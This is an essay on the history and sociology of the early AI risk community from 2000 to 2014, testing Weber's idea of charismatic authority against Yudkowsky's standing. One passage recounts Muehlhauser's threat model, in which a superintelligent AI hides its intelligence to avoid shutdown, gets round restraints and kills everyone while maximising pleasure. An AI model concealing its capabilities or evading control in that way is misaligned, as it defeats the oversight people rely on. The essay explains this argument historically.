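# Founding essays and self-taught authority in the early AI risk community, 2000 to 2014

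## The people, institutions and writings

Between 2000 and 2014, a small online community argued that machines might become far more intelligent than people, and that this could end in disaster unless someone worked out beforehand how to make them safe. Its members met on mailing lists and blogs and supported a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Their best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had attended neither high school nor college. He co-founded the institute, founded the blog LessWrong, and wrote the essays that became the community's foundational reading, as well as a very long Harry Potter fan novel. Economists, philosophers and a well-known inventor also wrote about this prospect in these years, several of them alongside him.

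In August 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's chief executive, told Reddit users that fewer than five people were doing serious technical research on the problem full time. The community's influence eventually reached much further. According to a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, he introduced the founders of the London start-up DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became the company's first major backer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

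### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the community's central argument in the 1960s, in a passage that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of what Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote after 2000 concerns that condition.

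In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky gave a simple model of whether an AI's self-improvement would run away. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size δ to itself, and the added intelligence lets it find a further improvement of size k × δ. The outcome depends on k. If k stays at 0.5, each improvement is half the size of the last and the total never exceeds 2δ. If k stays at 1.5, the tenth improvement is about 38 times the size of the first. Yudkowsky thought k would probably stay above 1 for a long run of improvements. He argued that computer chess had not hit diminishing returns at the human level, and that our ancestors became vastly more capable than chimpanzees without needing vastly bigger brains. These are only analogies, since people improved the chess programs and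 natural selection improved the hominids, so neither case measures how well a machine would improve itself. Yudkowsky also said that nobody had a graph of progress toward the threshold, and that nobody could know whether the event was near or far.

A "seed AI" was a hypothetical program at the start of such a loop, able to improve its own design repeatedly until it far exceeded human intelligence. The broader term, "singularity", caused confusion from the beginning. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three meanings. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor, meant accelerating change, in which technology follows curves smooth enough to extrapolate. Vinge, who coined the term, meant a horizon past which prediction fails, because nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do. Good and Yudkowsky meant an intelligence explosion. In their strong forms, the three meanings contradict one another. For example, someone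 who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 is making the kind of forecast Vinge thought impossible, and is assuming that smarter machines would not break the trend. In the following chapters, "singularity" means the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and a "singularitarian" is someone who expects it to transform the world and works to bring it about safely or soon.

Yudkowsky's circle came to fear the singularity that Kurzweil's readers could look forward to. Muehlhauser gave one of the plainest accounts of why in 2011, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*. In his example, programmers give a very powerful AI the goal of maximising pleasure. It might turn most of the Earth's resources into computing machinery, killing everyone in the process, and then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that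 each repeat the single most pleasurable experience possible. The AI would have done exactly what its programmers wrote, but they would have left out novelty, exploration and the other things people value besides pleasure.

The example assumes that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a machine does not become kinder as it becomes cleverer. The circle later labelled this claim orthogonality. The example also assumes that an off switch would not help. Muehlhauser argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that it could not achieve its goals if someone turned it off, and so would hide how intelligent and dangerous it was. Even if one team did shut its AI down, other teams would be only months or a few years behind. Rules and restraints would also fail, because a much cleverer machine would find a way round them. The remaining option was to build a machine with the right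 goals from the start. Yudkowsky's early term for this was "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligent AI whose goals stay good for people.

Outsiders often objected. One Reddit user told Muehlhauser in 2012 that human values vary too much to yield a coherent goal for a machine, and Muehlhauser granted that Friendly AI might turn out to be incoherent and therefore impossible. Horgan had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that some people will be escapist whatever the facts about algorithms are, so psychoanalysing believers gives almost no information about those facts. The reply is good, and it also limits what a study of the community's authority can show, because how people came to hold a belief does not settle whether it is true.

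### Who they were

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago. According to DT Next, he left school after the eighth grade because of chronic health problems and never went back, read science fiction, taught himself computer science and joined a group of futurists online. He co-founded the institute at twenty. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel met Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was a teenager, and recalled many years later that he "seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough" to create a machine with general intelligence. Horgan, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything, found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his prose and considered it part of his charm.

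Muehlhauser took a similar path. He studied psychology at university but decided that he learned better and faster alone. The interviewer whose notes appear in Ciencia en Canoa's *Luke Muehlhauser on Singularity 1on1* (2015) raised his lack of a degree as a criticism. LessWrong readers vote on each other's posts, and the votes add up to a number called karma. Muehlhauser first caught the institute's attention by collecting more than 10,000 karma points very quickly. He arrived as an intern in April 2011, joined the staff in September and was running the organisation by November. A university would hardly have promoted anyone in that way, but the readers' votes were still a kind of test.

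Two other writers used pen names. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Scott Alexander explains that he began blogging in college under his first and middle names and continued through medical school and his hospital training. On LessWrong he first wrote as Yvain. According to EA Forum's *Scott Alexander*, he studied philosophy as an undergraduate, graduated from an Irish medical school in 2012 and became a psychiatrist. His qualifications were therefore in medicine, and he was still earning them for much of the period. Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is the pseudonym of an essayist whose readers had no academic credentials to check. *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han's essay on the community's blogs, names Gwern's list of books read as one of those from which a curious person could reconstruct the "shadow canon" of Silicon Valley. Han notes that many of the bloggers published as if tenure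 depended on it, though most of the blogs had no institutional affiliation.

Robin Hanson had an ordinary tenure-track job. He holds a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He joined the university's economics faculty in 1999, according to his department's page, *Robin D Hanson*. The Singularity Institute was founded a year later.

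Nick Bostrom's record was still more conventional. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000, lectured at Yale, held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford, and from 2005 directed Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute. In 1998 he had already published a paper on how long superintelligence might take to arrive. Kurzweil's standing was different. Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil* lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and literature from MIT, eleven honorary doctorates and the National Medal of Technology for 1999. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, in 1975 he developed the first machine to read printed text aloud, after talking with a blind man on an aeroplane.

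People with credentials took part from early on in the same discussions as self-taught writers. Bostrom, Hanson, Kurzweil, the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. An early contributor list for Overcoming Bias, the group blog that Hanson started in 2006, has 21 names, including the philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Justin Wolfers. Yudkowsky is second on the list, between Bostrom and Hanson. Bostrom also co-edited a volume on global catastrophes for Oxford University Press in 2008 that included chapters by Yudkowsky, and he later co-wrote papers with both Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. In 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky in the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

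Perhaps the professors vouched for the autodidact, and readers who trusted him were indirectly trusting Oxford. Or perhaps their presence makes his position more striking, because readers who wanted a credentialed guide to the same subject had several available, and many chose him anyway. No one could hold a degree in superintelligence, and a doctorate in economics or philosophy was only weak evidence that someone knew what a self-improving machine would do, so readers had to judge by something other than credentials.

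### From the Extropians to *Superintelligence*

The Extropians were technological optimists who hoped to use science to escape ordinary human limits. Over about eight years, some 2,000 people sent roughly 130,000 messages to their mailing list, on subjects from cryonics and nanotechnology to morality and AI, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Most of the later dates below come from Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

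| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and others debate on the Extropians mailing list |
| February 2000 | The first message goes out on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a list devoted to superintelligence and related subjects |
| July 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky becomes a leading contributor |
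| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, using his Overcoming Bias posts as seed material |
| February 2010 | Yudkowsky publishes the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute renames itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

The institute's founders originally planned to build AI themselves. Its first tax filing listed its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky's founding papers were partly designs for one. By 2013 the stated aim was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, whoever created it. The readership also changed. SL4 was a list for people who already cared about superintelligence, whereas Overcoming Bias and LessWrong drew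 readers with essays on how to think clearly, and some of those readers went on to the essays about AI. *Rational Magic*, an outsider's history of the movement in The New Atlantis, describes the commenters as a mixture of the traditionally educated and autodidacts, most of them drawn to science and engineering.

This report stops in 2014 because from then on a newcomer could easily meet the argument for the first time in a book by an Oxford professor. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence in journals for sixteen years, but that year *Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. After that, trust in Yudkowsky is much harder to tell from trust in a university. Large institutions were also getting involved. Google bought DeepMind in the same year. Muehlhauser left the institute in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where he came to lead the funding of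 work on AI policy, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000. By then the institute had turned away from public outreach and toward mathematics. HPMOR ran past the cutoff, until March 2015, but nearly all of it had appeared by the end of 2014.

Before that date the writers had little formal power. Yudkowsky could not award degrees or grant tenure, and he could offer jobs only at a very small nonprofit. Many people nonetheless read hundreds of his essays, and some changed their careers. They may have believed what he wrote because he wrote it, which would fit what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, obedience that rests on devotion to a person credited with exceptional gifts. Or they may have accepted arguments that would have persuaded them whoever had written them. The two can look alike from outside.

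## How Weber separates charismatic authority from influence

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning. People call a physicist an authority on black holes because she knows a great deal about them and others listen to her. In Weber's sense, she has authority over her listeners only if she can tell them to do something and expect them to do it. His German term, *Herrschaft*, also means rule or domination, and the 1947 English translation often renders it as "imperative control". Whether the early AI risk community had a charismatic leader therefore depends first on whether anyone in it gave orders that others followed.

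### Commands and obedience

Weber defined obedience just as strictly. A person obeys when she takes the content of a command as the basis of her action for its own sake, whatever she thinks of that content. A clerk who files a form because her manager told her to is obeying, even if she considers the form useless, but a clerk who files it because a colleague showed her that it would save time later is not. Both clerks do the same thing, so an observer has to find out what each would have done if she had disagreed. Someone who likes every order she receives may still be obeying, because Weber held that for his purposes it makes no difference whether a follower submits or sympathetically agrees.

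Weber also named several kinds of superiority that give one person a hold over others without amounting to authority. A monopolist can dictate prices, and other people gain influence through erotic attractiveness or "skill in sport or in discussion". Essays and blog comments are forms of discussion, so a writer who wins arguments with thousands of strangers has only influence so far. Weber illustrates the difference with a big bank. If the bank can force others into a cartel, it has power over them but not yet authority. It gains authority if its managers can give those banks orders, supervise how they carry them out, and expect obedience regardless of what the orders contain.

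Weber admitted that the transition from influence to authority is gradual. A salon, a circle of educated people who meet regularly at a host's house, can come very close to being a system of authority without becoming one. Weber did not say why, but presumably the host decides whom to invite and whose remarks deserve attention, and guests learn which opinions will get them invited back. An online forum with a founder and a set of regulars has much in common with a salon. Its moderators can also delete posts, which is a small exercise of real authority, but that power comes with running the website, and anyone else who ran it would have it too.

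Weber thought that authority reaches further into ordinary life than people notice. Schools, for instance, help decide which speech and writing count as correct. A community's shared jargon is still only weak evidence of authority, because although it may come from an authority, people also pick up words from friends and from books they enjoy.

Weber argues that no system of authority relies for long on habit, affection and self-interest alone, and that those in charge also try to make people believe they have a right to command. Legal authority rests on impersonal rules and the offices they create, traditional authority on the sanctity of old customs, and charismatic authority on devotion to one person's exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character and to the order that person reveals or lays down. These are ideal types, which Weber made deliberately sharp and which real cases only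 approximate. The Singularity Institute had some legal authority over its few employees, and the movement, only a few years old, had hardly any traditions to invoke. If people the institute did not employ obeyed someone in the movement, charisma is the most likely of Weber's three explanations, but it is also possible that nobody was obeying anyone.

### Six tests

Six features can be used to distinguish charismatic authority from influence in a historical case. Weber described the form each takes in charismatic authority, and the contrasting signs of influence follow from his definitions.

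1. Followers credit the leader with an exceptional gift. Weber meant powers or qualities that ordinary people cannot acquire, whether followers consider them divine or merely extraordinary. It is irrelevant to the definition whether the leader really has them, and Weber put raging warriors and shamans on the same level as the people whom convention calls great heroes. Readers who believed that a writer could see truths closed to everyone else, however hard they studied, would be evidence of charisma. Readers who found him unusually clever or well informed would be evidence of influence, since other people are clever too. The writer's opinion of himself settles nothing. Goertzel's recollection that the young Yudkowsky thought himself uniquely able to build a general AI is about Yudkowsky, whereas Weber's definition is about followers.

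2. Followers have a duty to recognise the gift. They give their recognition freely, but the leader does not treat it as a favour or a vote. Weber wrote that no prophet has ever considered his gift dependent on what the masses thought of him, and that war leaders met those who stayed at home with disdain, even when joining the expedition was formally voluntary. A community that treated a doubter as disloyal to the leader would be showing charisma. If it treated the doubter as mistaken, or thanked him for the objection, it would be showing influence. Moral arguments complicate this test, because someone who expects a catastrophe may well tell others that they ought to help prevent it. That duty is owed to the people in danger. A charismatic duty is owed to the leader.

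3. The leader must supply proof. Originally this was always a miracle, and later it could be victory or any success that benefited the followers. If success fails him for long, his authority will probably disappear. In China, according to Weber, floods and droughts as well as defeats obliged the emperor to do public penance and could even cost him the throne. An ordinary expert also loses trust after bad mistakes, so the kind of proof matters. A flood shows nothing about an emperor's competence. If readers trusted a writer on AI because he had written a gripping novel, that would resemble charismatic proof. If they trusted him because his earlier claims about AI had turned out to be correct, that would be an ordinary inference from a track record. An argument needs no proof of this kind at all, since it is as good after its author's disgrace as it was before.

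4. The leader calls helpers and does not appoint them. In the pure type there are no officials, careers, promotions or salaries. The leader summons people because of gifts that he sees in them, and he intervenes when he thinks them unequal to their task. Job advertisements, employment contracts and a board of directors are all signs of ordinary organisation. Muehlhauser's rise from intern to head of the institute within a year was fast enough to look like a call, but he had first come to notice through the votes of LessWrong readers, and he was rising through titles and posts that already existed.

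5. Followers support the leader with gifts. Pure charisma, Weber wrote, despises the steady pursuit of a regular income, though this often remains more of an ideal than a fact. Prophets have nearly always lived on voluntary donations, sometimes very large ones. Weber added a literary case, the circle around the German poet Stefan George, which at least in its original intention was for people with private incomes who did not need to earn a living. Royalties, fees and subscriptions indicate an ordinary writer with customers. Donations are harder to interpret, because every charity depends on them, and one has to ask whether donors were paying for a programme of work or for the upkeep of a particular man.

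6. The leader lays new obligations on people in opposition to the rules they have received. Weber's formula for this comes from the Gospels: "It is written . . . , but I say unto you . . .". The new rule binds because of who announced it. When two leaders of this kind conflict, only some sort of contest can settle the matter, and the loser is guilty of a wrong. A writer who tells readers to abandon a common belief because it violates probability theory is doing something different, even if his tone is imperious. He is appealing to a rule that binds him as well, and a reader who knows the mathematics can use it against him.

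Some of these tests are more informative than others. Many start-ups and amateur societies recruit by personal invitation, and most small charities live on gifts, so a community could pass those two tests without charismatic authority. If people consider it a duty to accept what one man tells them, that is much harder to explain any other way. All of the tests also allow for degrees. A forum might treat its founder as slightly more than a clever man, while a few of its members treat him as much more.

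### Prophet, teacher and head of a school

In his writings on religion, Weber drew further distinctions that fit a community of readers rather better than his remarks on kings and warlords. He defined a prophet as an individual bearer of charisma who proclaims a religious teaching or divine commandment because of a personal mission. A priest has authority because he holds an office in a sacred tradition. A magician relies on personal gifts, as a prophet does, but sells his services and has little to teach. The typical prophet spreads ideas for their own sake and takes no regular fee.

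Teachers can come very close to prophets. Weber described the Hindu guru, to whom every young man of good family owed years of unconditional obedience, ahead even of his obligations to his parents. But the guru was not a prophet, because he was commissioned to pass on knowledge he had acquired from others. A disciple can thus obey a teacher absolutely even if the teacher has no charisma of his own. Evidence of deference inside a community would therefore not be enough to show that its leader is charismatic in Weber's sense.

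The head of a philosophical school is even further from the prophet. Weber's examples are Confucius and Plato, who differed mainly in how much they tried to influence princes. He thought such men lacked the "vital emotional preaching" that marks a prophet. He allowed that this preaching could be written, either as a pamphlet or as a sacred text such as the chapters of the Koran, and he placed the prophet's activity nearer to that of the popular orator or political journalist than to that of the teacher. A writer whom most followers know only through a screen could therefore still be a prophet. But emotional prose would not be enough, because Weber's decisive criterion is that the prophet proclaims a truth about salvation received through personal revelation. He excluded Socrates, whose inner voice only warned him against particular actions, and Luther and Calvin, who claimed no new revelation.

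He also divided prophets into two kinds. An ethical prophet, such as Muhammad, transmits the will of a god and demands obedience as a duty. An exemplary prophet, such as the Buddha, shows others a path by following it himself, and appeals to their own interest in being saved. An essayist who teaches people to reason better, and offers his own reasoning as a model, resembles the exemplary kind much more than the ethical. This matters for the tests above because an exemplary prophet does not preach a duty of obedience, so a researcher who looked only for commands would miss him. But teaching by example does not make someone a prophet, since a good piano teacher does it too. For the comparison to hold, the essayist's followers would have to expect something like salvation from his path. They would also have to organise their lives around a single meaning they had learned from him, because Weber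 thought that every prophet, of either kind, gives his followers a unified view of life and the world.

Others preserve a prophet's words after him. Weber distinguished canonical writings, which contain the revelations and traditions themselves, from dogmas, which are the priests' interpretations of those writings. Priests usually fixed a canon when rivals threatened them. The early Christian church did so against the Gnostics, whose promise of salvation through special knowledge appealed to intellectuals, and Buddhists fixed the Pali canon against the growing popular movement of the Mahayana. Without such a threat, formal canonisation took place very slowly. Closing a canon was usually justified by the claim that the prophetic gift had existed only during a certain period in the past. For the rabbis this period ran from Moses to Alexander the Great, and for the Catholic Church it was the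 age of the apostles. The contents of a canon could be rather miscellaneous, as with the love poem in the Old Testament and one of Paul's private letters in the New.

Weber argued that once a religious community exists, it needs dogma to set it apart from its competitors. Its priests emphasise these differences partly to fight the indifference of ordinary members and partly to make it harder for them to leave. Preaching becomes less important as the movement settles into routine, because eloquence is a personal gift that an institution cannot count on.

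Many groups have required reading without having a canon in this sense. A physics department expects its students to know certain textbooks, and replaces them when better ones come out. Han's "shadow canon" of Silicon Valley is a canon only loosely, since it consists of books that ambitious people happen to have read. To find Weber's kind of canon in an online community, one would look for a person or group that decided which texts belonged, a belief that nobody could now write anything to equal them, and recognised interpreters whose reading settled disputes. If members kept correcting and disputing the essays in the comments, they were treating the essays as textbooks.

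### Does charisma lie in the leader or in the followers?

Scholars disagree about whether Weber located charisma in the leader or in the situation, and their disagreement affects what should count as evidence. In *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, Barisione argues that political scientists and psychologists spent a century reading Weber's charisma as roughly the personal magnetism of everyday speech, largely because Weber discusses only the leader's personal qualities in his late lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Elsewhere Weber wrote that an extraordinary event, such as a drought or a military threat, activates the charisma of a hero or magician who has little influence in normal times. Barisione concludes that the crisis and the public's hope of rescue explain most of the leader's charisma, and that the leader is whoever occupies the right position. He acknowledges that Weber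 also called charisma a highly individual quality that can develop only where its germ already exists, but he considers such passages marginal.

Smith (2013), in *Charisma disenchanted*, reaches a related conclusion through a close reading of Weber and his critics. Smith argues that charismatic authority is a social status that comes more from followers' recognition than from leaders' magnetism, so would-be leaders depend on the public's choice and can never be sure of it. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went further. Barisione reports that Bourdieu thought a group authorises someone to speak for it in a crisis, then marvels at his mysterious power, mistaking its own work for a gift of nature. Bourdieu also held that charisma is a dimension of all power and not a separate type of authority. If Bourdieu was right about this, finding some charisma in a community would not distinguish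 it from other groups, such as university departments, which would all have some too.

Weber defined charismatic authority by how those subject to it actually regard the person, and wrote that this alone matters. The best evidence is therefore what readers did and wrote, and descriptions of a leader's manner or prose style are worth much less. The definition does not explain why followers chose one person over another. According to *Charisma and Representation* (2018), a long blog essay, some people have a real talent for binding others to them, but talent explains too little. Hipólito Yrigoyen, who became president of Argentina in 1916, gave almost no speeches. He received his followers one at a time in a small dark office, where his obscure remarks convinced many of them that he was a saint. His hold on them did not last through his time in office.

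The same essay defines charismatic authority in terms of probability. A leader has it when followers hold an extremely strong "prior" (the degree of belief they bring to new evidence) that he will act in their interests. The stronger the prior, the more failures he can survive, and followers will tend to explain away the small ones. This makes charisma a matter of degree, with ordinary contractual trust at the other end of the scale. It also weakens the test of proof, because a leader might keep his following after a failed prediction either because followers trust him blindly or because they were interested in his arguments and never relied on his predictions. To tell which, one would have to check whether they noticed the failure and what they said about it.

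Weber's emphasis on crisis is harder to apply to AI. In his examples, everyone can see the drought or the enemy before anyone offers a remedy. Between 2000 and 2014 there was no visible emergency, and many readers learned of the danger from the person who proposed to deal with it. They had to find his argument at least partly convincing before they could feel they needed him. This is some evidence that the relationship began as influence, though devotion may have followed.

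Barisione also draws attention to two passages that blur the line between charisma and other kinds of standing. Weber wrote of a charisma of office, the belief that an institution is in a state of grace regardless of who represents it. Someone who believes a professor simply because he is at Oxford may be showing a little of this, so established authors do not necessarily owe all their standing to rational grounds. Weber also wrote of a charisma of rhetoric, which appears in election campaigns when emotional effect displaces content that listeners could check. This seems to contradict his statement that skill in discussion is mere influence, but the two are compatible if the difference lies in what the eloquence makes people believe. An essay that convinces readers of a claim about AI has influenced them, while one that convinces them chiefly of the author's greatness has worked through charisma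 of rhetoric.

A community devoted to rational thinking can still be charismatic in Weber's sense, although he called charisma irrational, meaning foreign to all rules, and contrasted it with "reason" as a revolutionary force. In his account, reason changes people from outside, by altering their situation and the problems they face, or else it makes them more intellectual, while charisma can change them from within, through suffering, conflict or enthusiasm. But elsewhere in the same posthumous work, he described the French Revolution's glorification of "Reason", which Robespierre raised almost to a religion, as charismatic, and as the last form that charisma had taken. People can evidently revere reason without doing much reasoning. A group that praises rationality may be using it, or may have made it sacred and taken one man as its representative, and the praise sounds the same in both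 cases. The difference would show in how the group responded when a member made a good argument against him.

### Believing something because someone said it

Weber wrote about commands, whereas the writers in this community mostly asked people to believe claims, such as that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control. Philosophers have a separate concept, epistemic authority, for authority over what a person believes.

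The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known account of epistemic authority in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), adapting the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She argued that when someone is an epistemic authority for me, his believing something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. For example, a patient who knows no medicine accepts her doctor's diagnosis instead of averaging it with her own. I am justified in deferring like this if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself.

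Jennifer Lackey, another American philosopher, objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when the authority has gone badly wrong. If he announces something monstrous, she has already agreed not to use the reasons that should make her doubt him. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions alongside all other evidence. Her objection is especially strong when a closed group has chosen a bad authority. Zagzebski can reply that the follower still judges the authority's reliability for herself and may withdraw that judgement, but this helps only if she keeps looking for reasons to withdraw it.

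Zagzebski's deference resembles Weber's obedience, because in both cases the follower stops relying on her own view of what she is told. But Weber's charismatic follower recognises the leader because it is her duty, while Zagzebski's believer defers because she has judged that deferring is her best way to reach the truth.

Suppose a reader signs up for cryonics after reading an essay that recommends it. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

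A reader who signs up for cryonics after reading an essay may have done so because of its argument that burial offers no chance of revival and preservation offers some. If cryonics will cost her $20,000 over her lifetime and a second life would be worth $1 million to her, signing up makes sense when the chance of success is above 2%, since 2% of $1 million is $20,000. After considering whether freezing destroys memories and whether the storage company will last for a century, she estimates the chance at 4%. This is influence in Weber's sense, and she would have made the same decision if the essay had been anonymous. If a neuroscientist later persuades her that the true figure is 1%, she will cancel, whatever the author thinks.

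She may instead have relied on the author's record. She cannot judge the neuroscience, but he was right on nine in ten of the earlier questions she could check. Before reading the essay, she put the odds that cryonics was worth the money at 1 to 20. If he would recommend it 90% of the time when it was worth the money and 10% of the time when it was not, his recommendation multiplies her odds by nine, to 9 to 20, or a probability of about 31%. This treats him as an adviser, as Lackey recommends, and other evidence can still lower the figure. If she followed Zagzebski, she would replace her own odds with his, perhaps 80%, because he is better placed to judge. Either way, she trusts him for a reason she could state, and she would trust anyone else with the same record. The reason may still be poor, because being right about probability puzzles is weak evidence that he is right about frozen brains.

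Or she may have signed up because he told his readers to. She has made no estimate of her own and has not asked how reliable he is on the subject. She considers him a man of exceptional gifts and would feel that she had failed him if she had not signed up. If he had told her to do something else, she would have done that instead. Weber would call this charismatic authority, because the obligation comes from the person and not from an office. If her employer had required her to enrol, it would have been legal authority.

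All of these readers sign the same contract. A count of signups could not distinguish them, and neither could the wording of the essay, since advisers use the imperative as freely as commanders do. Their reactions would reveal more if the author changed his mind. The reader who had followed the argument would ask him why, the one who had relied on his record would lower her estimate somewhat, and the obedient one would cancel. Real people often have several of these motives at once and may be wrong about which was decisive.

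### The present-day label of prophet

Writers in 2025 and 2026 regularly called Yudkowsky a prophet. The New York Times (2025) titled its profile of him *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* and described him as Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher". The Spectator called him "the leading prophet of AI doom" just after he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Duncan (2026) used section headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles" in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical essay on the community.

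Yudkowsky is a prophet of doom in the ordinary sense, because he predicts a disaster, but Weber's prophet need not predict anything. To call Yudkowsky a prophet in Weber's sense, one would have to show that he proclaimed a truth about salvation based on a personal revelation, and that his followers accepted it because of a gift they saw in him. A forecast backed by reasons that anyone can dispute does not meet that description, however frightening it is. The label also dates from more than a decade after the period in question, when he was campaigning before a mass audience to halt the development of AI, so it cannot show how a reader of his blog regarded him in 2008.

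Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review of the book, uses a different word, "guru", which Weber would have kept apart from "prophet". Weber's guru passes on knowledge he has acquired, which might suit a writer who explained probability theory and cognitive psychology to beginners. But the guru also had a recognised commission to teach and an absolute claim on his pupils' obedience. Yudkowsky had no such commission, and by Watkins's own account he wrote a long series of posts to answer commenters on his blog who were hard to convince. Watkins also calls Scott Alexander Yudkowsky's "disciple and interlocutor", but a disciple of Weber's guru was in no position to argue back as an interlocutor does.

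According to DT Next, Yudkowsky at first resisted the profile because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. A leader who demanded recognition as his due would be unlikely to say this, so the remark counts somewhat against Yudkowsky meeting Weber's second test. It is weak evidence about the other tests, because Weber held that followers attribute the gift to the leader, and they can revere him even if he asks them not to.

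Members of the community also used religious vocabulary, and not only for Yudkowsky. Duncan describes how Raymond Arnold, a web developer, invited nineteen friends to a New York apartment in 2011 for a winter ceremony with songs about early campfires and future technologies. It became an annual public event, and Arnold has described his role as that of a "village priest". Weber would have expected a ceremony like this after a prophet's first success, when disciples try to make his message permanent. But he also wrote that religious communities can form without a prophet, and friends have often sung together in midwinter without being under anyone's authority.

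## The Singularity Institute's founding papers, 2000 to 2006

In November 1996, at seventeen, Yudkowsky wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay on smarter-than-human intelligence. In 1998 he wrote *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a sketch of a program that could improve its own design. By March 1999 singularitarians had a mailing list. Timelines quotes the list's page, which told subscribers to treat it as under the control of "the individual Eliezer Yudkowsky". That June a reader asked whether he had started building the program. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he thought about it a lot, because it was his "lifegoal", but that he first had to make sure there would be an internet that could run it and programmers who could code it.

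Yudkowsky could publish all of this without anyone's permission, and his likeliest supporters were already on the Extropians list, where he met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. On 1 January 2000 he published two long documents, one defining what a singularitarian was and the other proposing an institute. In May he published a new version of his design, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000). In it he asked readers to tell their friends and declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He hoped to take a printout to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology. The credentials he listed were membership of the Extropy Institute and the title of senior associate at Foresight. Two months later he, Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta.

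Yudkowsky had readers before he had a position at the institute. Atkins had been on the same list as Yudkowsky for several years, so the standing Yudkowsky already had with him could not have come from the institute.

### What the papers asked of their readers

LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* credits the word "singularitarian" to Mark Plus. An earlier definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, reserved the word for people who worked to bring one about. By his rough measure of commitment, helping when an opportunity turned up counted as 25%, looking for opportunities as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

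Yudkowsky called the best outcome "Apotheosis", meaning endless life and endless growth in mind and strength for every human being. He wrote that he could look any suffering person in the eye without guilt, because he was working to end all suffering permanently. Weber's prophet offers salvation and a unified view of life, and Yudkowsky came close to offering both, but he did not base them on revelation. One of the four principles in his definition of a singularitarian required regarding the singularity as a natural event that technology would trigger. Someone who identified it with Armageddon could still help if he kept the two terms separate and kept his religion out of the engineering.

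Yudkowsky also denied that he could give orders. In the version he revised in April 2001, he wrote under the heading "Independence" that neither he nor Vinge nor the institute had any authority over other singularitarians, except what they voluntarily granted. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out his plan, and Bob hires Carol for her skill. According to Yudkowsky, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are using one another to reach a goal they already had. Charismatic authority, by contrast, makes obedience a duty. He warned that the principle might reflect his own philosophy more than other people's. The exception for authority "voluntarily granted" also leaves room for charismatic authority, because the followers Weber describes give their recognition freely too. The disclaimer is good evidence that Yudkowsky did not demand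 obedience, but hardly any evidence about whether he received it.

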